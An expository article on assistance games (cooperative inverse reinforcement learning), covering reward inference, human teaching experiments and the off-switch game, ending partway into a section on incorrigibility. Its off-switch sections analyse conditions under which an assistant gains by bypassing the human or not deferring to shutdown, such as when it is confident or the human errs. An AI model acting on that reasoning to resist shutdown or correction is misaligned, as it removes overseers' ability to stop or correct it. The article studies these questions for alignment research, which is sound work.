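# Assistance games: helping a human whose reward the assistant does not know, and scaling the solution with AlphaZero-style planning

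## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI assistant who work toward the same goal, which only the human knows. The assistant has to learn the goal by watching what the human does, while also helping. Researchers use the model to work out how such an assistant should behave. Some also propose it as an approach to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

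One of these games takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had people build houses there with a trained assistant. The person could see a transparent blueprint of the planned house, but the assistant could not. In one published recording, the person first marks out the edge of the foundation. The assistant then starts breaking the blocks inside the outline, and they finish the foundation together. Players cannot send messages and can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. But the outline is good evidence that the blocks inside it need to be removed, whatever the roof will look like. The assistant needs to know much more about the plan to help with final decorations.

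### The pieces of the game

The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of planning by a single player. An MDP has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81 now. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

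An assistance game adds a second player and takes away one piece of knowledge. In the definition that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave, the game consists of:

- a set of world states, S;
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant (the R stands for "robot", the older papers' word);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of the next state s′ after both have acted;
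- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and reward parameters;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the assistant does not, but both know P₀. At each step, the two players see the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other chose. Both then receive the same reward, and the game moves to the next state. In some versions, the players take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human goes first at every step, so the assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own.

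In the Minecraft game, θ is the plan of the house, and a block that brings the building closer to the plan earns +1. But θ can be any information that determines the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming task, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

The players' policies are πᴴ and πᴿ. The human's policy can use θ. The assistant's policy can use only the history of states and actions so far. (Earning a reward does not mean seeing it: in the 2016 definition the reward is not among the things on which the assistant's policy may depend.) A pair of policies has a single score, the joint expected return:

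J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t = 1, 2, and so on. The expectation E averages over the draw of θ and the starting state, and over any randomness in the world and the two policies.

Since J is both players' score, they have no conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for an employee with their own desires. The assistant has no desires of its own, so problems between the two players arise only because one of them lacks information. If the designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the assistant.

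### What the assistant believes

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the player sees only part of the state. In an MDP the player needs to know only the current state, but in a POMDP earlier observations also matter because they may carry clues about the hidden part. The player can summarize the history as a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden part, and act on that.

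For the assistant the hidden part is θ. It starts from the prior and updates by Bayes' rule each time the human acts. The new probability of each θ is proportional to the old probability multiplied by the chance that a human with that θ would have done what this human just did:

b′(θ) = b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ̃)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible θ̃ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

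An example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrates the rule. A human and an assistant are building one of two Tetris shapes, A or B, and have stacked two blocks so far. The human can put the next block at the side or on top. If the goal is A, only the side makes progress. If the goal is B, both placements do, and a human who works as though alone picks between them at random. Suppose the assistant starts with probability 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B, and the human places a block at the side. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that placement gives 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for A and 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The assistant still considers B more likely, even though the human made the only move that makes progress towards A.

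Now suppose that a human who wants B would always put the block on top. The product for B becomes zero, so the assistant can conclude from the same block at the side that the goal is A. What the assistant can learn from an action therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this a distinctive feature of assistance games. The human chooses the link between hidden facts and observations, which is fixed in an ordinary POMDP.

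### Fixing the human's policy, or choosing both

An assistance game gives rise to two quite different problems. The easier one is to find a best response to a fixed human policy πᴴ, meaning an assistant policy πᴿ that maximizes J(πᴴ, πᴿ).

Once πᴴ is fixed, the human is in effect part of the environment, reacting to the state of the world with known probabilities. The game becomes a one-player problem, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP, crediting the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and coauthors. Each state of the POMDP pairs a world state with a value of θ. The assistant sees the world state but not θ, which stays the same throughout. When the assistant takes action aᴿ in world state s, the probability of reaching s′ is the average of T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) over the human's possible actions, weighted by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The expected reward is averaged in the same way. The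 assistant also observes the human's actions, which are its evidence about θ. A policy has the same expected return in this POMDP as in the game with that human, so an optimal policy for the POMDP is a best response to πᴴ.

This reduction lets designers use any method for one-player problems, including reinforcement learning, to solve the game. But they have to supply the human model πᴴ, and the best response to a bad model may be poor help for a real person.

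The older of the two founding papers, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), already had the problem in this one-player form. It defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant watches somebody pursue a goal that it cannot see, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. (A 2007 conference version used the phrase "assistant POMDP".) The model includes the person's policy, along with the states and the transition rule, and that policy "need not be optimal in any sense". Fern and colleagues describe this as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, with the assistant placed in one of them without knowing which. In the worst case it is no easier than a general POMDP, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. They proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, so no fast algorithm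 for it is known. This holds even when every action has a certain effect, because the person's behaviour can still be unpredictable.

The harder question is which pair of policies is best when both the human's and the assistant's can be chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues framed the problem this way so that the human would be a player. If the human were part of the environment, their behavior would stay the same however the assistant interpreted it. As a player, the human can teach the assistant by giving up a little reward now to show it something that will increase reward later.

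They proved that this problem, too, reduces to a POMDP. Its single player is an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The number of hidden states is manageable, at |S| times |Θ|, but even 10 human actions and 20 possible values of θ give 10²⁰ possible rules at every step. The proof also implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, so neither player needs to remember the rest of the history.

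Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of policies is not the same as knowing how to help a real person. The best pair shows what the human and the assistant could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, but nobody can program the human's half. There may also be several best pairs. If two gestures could signal two goals equally well, either code works, provided both players use the same one. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a game in which the human's actions can serve purely as a code for the assistant. The players learned as well as any pair could when their codes matched, but could do arbitrarily badly when they didn't. A best response to a realistic human model gives up some of the reward a perfect partnership might earn, but it doesn't require the person to have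 learned a convention that only the designers know.

### Why it is a route to value alignment

Assistance games respond to a worry that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they "really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with this warning, then give the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

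Stuart Russell, a coauthor of that paper, thinks the fault lies in how the field defines intelligence. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the usual approach, in which designers write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, but outside such artificial settings designers have very little chance of writing down what people want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine with a faulty objective is more dangerous.

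An obvious remedy is to have the machine infer the objective from human behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which was developed long before assistance games, does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behavior. This is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward function and produces behavior. IRL assumes that the observed behavior is optimal, or nearly so. A common version assumes a noisily rational human, whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, but who sometimes chooses a worse one.

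Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using plain IRL for alignment. One is that the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own, so a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a robot that learned from a person's morning routine this way would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. It should instead make the coffee while the person is washing. The assistance game easily fixes this flaw by defining the assistant's reward as the human's reward, so what the assistant learns about θ only helps it serve the human.

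IRL's other, deeper flaw is that it assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. The efficient way to make a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone else to make one. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL includes neither the teaching nor the questions. In game terms, IRL is what an assistant needs for a best response to a human who behaves as though alone, but the best pair of strategies in general requires the human to behave differently.

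This ancestry explains the original name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Most researchers now use "assistance game" and treat the two names as synonyms. Russell describes assistance games as "originally known as" CIRL games, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the older name as an alternative. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes the two. He told AXRP that CIRL is the simplest base case of a wider class, which also includes games with several people or with rewards that change. The newer name also has the advantage of naming the problem, whereas the older one sounds like a particular method of solving it.

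Russell condensed the approach into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is uncertain at first about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Russell defines behavior broadly, to include commands, requests and even inaction. In the formal game, the three principles correspond to the shared reward function, the prior over θ, and the human's actions as evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the principles to define alignment in an assistance game.

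Uncertainty about the reward changes how an assistant should act when it can still learn more about that reward. It then has a reason to watch, to ask, to hold off on steps it could not undo and, under certain conditions, to let a person switch it off. Russell grants that if no further evidence can ever arrive, the assistant can correctly average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and pursue the average like any other fixed objective. When evidence can arrive, this method fails because the average leaves out the value of learning more.

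Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that he saw assistance games primarily as an analytical tool. He thought that merely building a system as the solution to such a game would not meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because the methods then available for tracking uncertainty were too weak for systems that powerful.

### What the setup assumes

The case for assistance games depends on the definition's assumptions that a reward function exists, that the human knows it, that the assistant's prior gives it nonzero probability, and that the human's behavior provides evidence about it.

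A reward function puts a number on every outcome, so a person who has one can rank any two options or call them equal. Benavoli and colleagues doubt that people always can. Someone choosing between two options they find incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an assistant that assumes a complete ranking will treat this as irrationality. Russell points out that preferences also change with experience. He asks whether the machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and he worries that it might nudge people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The 2016 definition leaves out such changes by keeping θ constant, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a new θ in every round.

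Even a person with settled preferences may not know them yet. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that methods that infer preferences from choices can fail when people are still learning what they like. A diner who orders a dish for the first time is partly finding out whether they like it, so the order is only weak evidence that they do.

The assumption about the prior is probably the most worrying, because more observation cannot fix it if it fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a θ that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the human does. If the true θ is missing from Θ, the assistant's belief has to settle on something else. Hadfield-Menell studies a related model in which a robot decides whether to follow a person's orders. If the robot's picture of the person's preferences leaves out something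 the person cares about, the robot goes on taking worse actions than it could, with positive probability, indefinitely. The Minecraft assistant had never seen the houses that people built with it, but training on many others gave it a usable idea of what a house might be.

The definition of an assistance game does not guarantee that the person's actions will provide evidence about their goal. Fern and colleagues use this gap in their hardness proof, constructing a game in which the person acts by tossing coins, so the actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They regard such cases as pathological, and real people are seldom so opaque. A more common problem is misleading behavior. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to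 lose. To avoid such conclusions, the machine needs a model of how people actually think and where they go wrong.

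## The paperclip and staple game: why a human should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts like an expert working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-move game to show that the person can sometimes earn more reward by teaching the assistant instead.

In the game, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two items. Written as (paperclips, staples), the human's options are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The assistant sees what the human made and then chooses (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), so it produces more in total if it makes both kinds. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human knows θ, but the assistant knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

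The human's items are worth at most 2, while the assistant's can be worth 90, so the human's move matters mostly for the information it gives the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call games of this kind apprenticeship games. They have a learning phase, in which the human can give demonstrations, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts alone.

### The assistant acts on the mean

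When the assistant moves, it has no more chances to learn about θ, so it only has to choose the best action given its current belief. The reward is linear in θ, so the expected value of p paperclips and q staples is mp + (1 − m)q, where m is the mean of the assistant's belief. The spread of the belief makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the deployment phase of any apprenticeship game, the assistant does best by acting as though the mean of its belief were the true θ.

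Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. An assistant that sees two staples then believes θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It expects 90 staples to be worth 75, 50 of each to be worth 50, and 90 paperclips to be worth 15, so it makes 90 staples. It would make 50 of each only if its mean for θ were between 4/9 and 5/9.

### The human gives up a little to say more

An expert acting alone chooses the most valuable of three moves. Making two staples is worth 2(1 − θ), making one staple and one paperclip is worth 1, and making two paperclips is worth 2θ. Two staples are best when θ is below 0.5, and two paperclips are best when it is above 0.5. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three moves are worth 1.

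Suppose the assistant expects the human to act like this expert. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and 90 of either kind would be worth only 45.

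A human who can predict these replies is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 of each | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is the best choice when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). This is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

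Suppose θ is 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant adds 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. A human who makes one of each earns 1 from their own move, but the assistant's reply is worth 50, for a total of 51. The human loses 0.02 on their own move and gains 4.1 from the assistant's.

The assistant has no reason to change its replies if it realizes that the human is doing this. If the human makes two staples, the assistant now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best reply. If the human makes one of each, the assistant infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this pair of policies is an equilibrium.

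Averaged over all values of θ, however, the gain is small. The human and the assistant earn 69 on average if the human plays as the expert, and about 69.27 if the human teaches. Teaching changes the human's move for only about 11% of the values of θ, and the average gain there is 2.5. Even if the assistant knew θ from the start, the average would rise only to about 69.28, so the human's one move achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

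The example was enough to prove a general theorem. In some apprenticeship games, if the assistant plays its best response to an expert acting alone, the human's best response is not to act like that expert. With br for "best response" and πᴱ for the expert's policy, this is

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The theorem implies that an assistant built on the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning can give people a reason to violate that assumption. It does not establish how often this happens or how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect such violations from experienced users.

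### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger game, where it made much more difference. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot moves on its own for the second half. The reward in each square depends on the square's distance from 3 points in one version of the game and 10 in the other. The robot knows where the points are, but not the weights that set how much each one adds to or subtracts from the reward. These weights are the hidden θ, and each is drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot estimates them by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats the human as a noisy expert.

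In the published example, an expert goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that area is, but little else. A human who is teaching visits both areas of high reward, so the robot learns the map much more accurately.

Finding the perfect lesson would take too much computation, so the simulated teacher used an approximate rule to choose its path τ:

τᴴ = argmax over τ of [ φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ]

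Here φ(τ) is a list of totals, one for each point, that measure how close the path stays to that point. The first term, φ(τ)ᵀθ, is the reward the human collects along the path. In the second term, φ_θ is the list of totals the robot would expect, on average, from a human with the true θ. The rule penalizes paths whose totals differ from φ_θ because the robot will later try to match the totals it has seen, and these need to be typical of the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to be informative.

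The test used 500 random settings of θ for each version of the game, with both kinds of human facing the same settings. Lower numbers are better on all three measures:

| Measure | Expert, 3 points | Teacher, 3 points | Expert, 10 points | Teacher, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

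Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on an estimate of θ instead of the true value. With 10 points, teaching cut the regret by almost three quarters but reduced the error in θ by only 13%. The robot could evidently act well with an estimate that was still quite wrong.

In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random moves learns nothing from the human's path. Many values of θ have the same best path, so if the robot expects perfect moves, the human has no way to show it which value is true.

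### Do people teach like this?

The simulated teacher knew how the robot would learn from its path, but real people usually don't. People also don't agree on policies with a robot beforehand, although the best pair of policies requires it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would arrive at such a pair. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) point out that when several conventions would work, people are good at settling on the most obvious one, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object. These researchers think robots will need to take this into account.

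There is good evidence that people change their behavior when teaching another person. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to cross a grid of colored tiles. Each of three colors was either safe or lost them two points, and the participants knew which colors were safe. Half of them earned points only for their own route. The other half also knew that someone else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

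The people who were only earning points took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked over several safe colors and often went back and forth between them. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Crossing safe tiles didn't lose them any points, and both groups earned about the same. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the value of the colors better from the teachers' routes, even though it is designed for routes taken by people who aren't teaching.

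In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people moved to one of three possible goals. Although reaching the goal was enough to reveal which one it was, people who were teaching were more likely to choose a route that made the goal clear early.

There is less evidence for robots. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. Only the person knew the recipe, and the pair had two steps to finish the dish. The first robot's policy came from solving the assistance game, so it assumed the person would teach. The second used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With two, three or four possible recipes, people did about equally well with both robots. When there were five, they succeeded significantly more often with the first robot.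 Ten of the 12 people preferred it.

Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she was working with. This suggests that some people teach without being asked. But the experimenters had told everyone which robot expected to be taught, ten of the participants had a technical background, and the task was very short. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

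### When the assistant wrongly expects to be taught

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant interprets the actions with that in mind. A literal human just pursues the goal, and a literal assistant assumes the human is doing so. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for an assistant to treat a pedagogic human as literal or a literal human as pedagogic.

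In one example, an assistant knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds and sees the person use the pavement. A literal assistant lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while a pragmatic assistant lowers it to zero because a teacher would have walked on the grass. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic assistant may be certain and wrong.

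Milli and Dragan proved that looking for a lesson that isn't there is never the better of the two mistakes. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic assistants. Then in any game where both players receive the same payoff J,

J(H₁, R₁) ≥ J(H₁, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes three steps. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so J(H₁, R₁) ≥ J(H₁, R₀). H₁ is, by definition, at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is, so J(H₁, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₀). R₀ is the best response to H₀, so J(H₀, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₁). The two mistakes are the pairings (H₁, R₀) and (H₀, R₁). The second, in which the assistant expects a lesson the human doesn't give, scores no higher than any other pairing.

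The gap can be zero, as in the paperclip game, where the literal and pragmatic assistants give the same replies. The average reward there is about 69.27 with a teaching human and 69 with an expert, whatever the assistant assumes. The human's behavior also mattered more than the assistant's assumption when Malik and colleagues simulated mismatched pairs in their cooking game. Pedagogic humans ended up with the right dish more than 90% of the time on average, even when they sometimes made mistakes. Literal humans who made no mistakes succeeded about 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant expected teaching. When literal humans did make mistakes, success was at most 41% with an assistant that expected teaching and 48% with one that had the correct model. Hadfield-Menell suggests that a mismatch has limited effects in this game because even a pedagogic human has to focus heavily on getting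 the dish made.

The pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, but not with real people. Milli and Dragan used the routes people had walked in the colored-tile experiment to test how well both kinds of assistant could guess which colors were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. Even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic assistant was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

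Part of the reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But a drop of that size would still have left the pragmatic assistant ahead, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

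A better model of human teaching may not solve this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior. It predicted people's moves much more accurately, but the assistant's guesses did not improve. They also constructed a small example in which one model of a person makes the observed behavior four times as likely as another does, yet gives a lower probability to the person's true goals (0.125 against 0.148). A model that predicts actions well does not necessarily help an assistant infer goals. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), however, a robot that learned the person's teaching strategy along with θ estimated θ more accurately.

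Another option is to help people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought solutions to their game might help with this, and Milli and Dragan suggest simpler robots may be easier to teach. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that a robot's success in learning from demonstrations depends heavily on how well the teacher understands how it learns. People can also improve with practice. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance based on machine teaching, a method for finding the examples that best teach a given learner. The robots' learning performance improved by 89% on the skill the novices had practiced teaching and by 70% on skills they had not practiced.

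## The off-switch game: when uncertainty about reward leads to deference

In the paperclip game, the human gave the assistant evidence about the reward by making staples or paperclips. Switching an assistant off also gives it evidence, because people usually do this when they dislike what it is about to do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when this evidence gives an assistant a reason not to disable its off switch.

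An assistant may have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Soares and coauthors tried to modify a given utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game instead starts with an agent that pursues the human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

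### Act, switch off or ask

The assistant is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which bypasses the human and earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

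Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Deferring to the human is then worth E[π(U)U]. An assistant that doesn't defer will choose the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative, so π(U)U equals U in the first case and 0 in the second. Either way, it is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ can't be negative. If the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is positive and deferring is better than any other move.

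Suppose the assistant believes that an action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average. If the assistant defers to a rational human, the human allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. Δ is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the expected loss that the human prevents (0.25 × 8).

Deferring also helps when the action looks bad. If the two probabilities are swapped, acting is worth −5, so an assistant deciding alone would switch itself off and get 0. Deferring is worth 1, because the human will allow the action in the one case in four where it is good.

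The argument depends on the human deciding whether to press the switch based on what the action is worth. If lightning cut the power half the time regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth only 0.5 in the first example, and the assistant would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 3(1 − e) − 2e, or 3 − 5e. Acting without deferring is worth 1, so the assistant earns more by bypassing the human when e is above 0.4.

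*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended this kind of calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. The assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the action's average value when good and when bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case.

In the example, the assistant has a reason to bypass the human only if the human sometimes stops good actions. Let f be the probability that the human stops a good action and g the probability that the human allows a bad one. Then Δ = 2 − 3f − 2g. A human who approves everything has f = 0 and g = 1, so Δ is zero and the assistant neither gains nor loses by asking. Since g is at most 1, Δ can be negative only when f is above zero.

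Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child access to an off switch.

They also analyzed a noisily rational human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

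Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit from the human's decisions depending on U, and the second is the average loss if the human overruled at random. The incentive to defer therefore grows with uncertainty and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. With a rational human and a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.40 when it is 2. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is less than 0.01.

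Designers can't just make the assistant as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game where the assistant got a noisy hint about U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more uncertainty, it deferred more readily but was less useful, and this loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

An assistant that is certain about the reward gains nothing by deferring. If it knows that U is 4, it gets 4 whether it acts or defers to a rational human, so Δ is zero. If the human has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping it, deferring is worth only 3.96, and the assistant should bypass the human. Similarly, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled will treat human intervention as a loss. This argument does not apply to an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and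 correctly models humans as the source of that goal.

### Deferring is not quite the same as learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem with a classic result about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Someone who learns which event E has happened can then choose the best action f for that event, so

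Σ P(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

The sum is over the events the person might learn about, and each maximum is over the available actions. In the off-switch game, the assistant learns from the human's answer whether U is positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the analogy with Good's decision maker is imperfect. Good's decision maker receives information and then chooses freely, but an assistant that defers has to accept the human's answer, so it gains information and gives up an option. Losing that option matters if the human's answer might be wrong, but not if the human is always right, because the assistant would then never want to overrule them.

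In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always correct, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. This threshold is much lower than the 40% in the earlier example because the assistant is already so confident in the booking that asking gains at most 0.5 on average, while a wrongly refused booking loses 45 on average.

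At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. If the assistant listens to Alice but keeps the final say, it will book the hotel whatever she says, so listening is worth exactly 40 and Good's theorem still holds.

Misleading answers are common. The assistant might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. One could reasonably object that an assistant should overrule people who are probably mistaken, and Neth agrees that this looks fine if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they didn't know how to write down the right reward function, and the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

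Good's theorem has other conditions that a real system might not meet. An agent may turn down free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because the information could mislead it, or if it isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Any practical system will probably have to approximate Bayesian updating, because exact updating takes so much computation. These points undermine the guarantee that an assistant will defer, but they don't establish how often it would refuse. Neth thinks the probability of refusal could be substantial, mainly because people often send misleading signals.

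### An error in the reward model

So far the assistant's beliefs have followed from the true prior and a true model of the reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. A system is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carey worries that people most need the off switch when something else in the system has already gone wrong.

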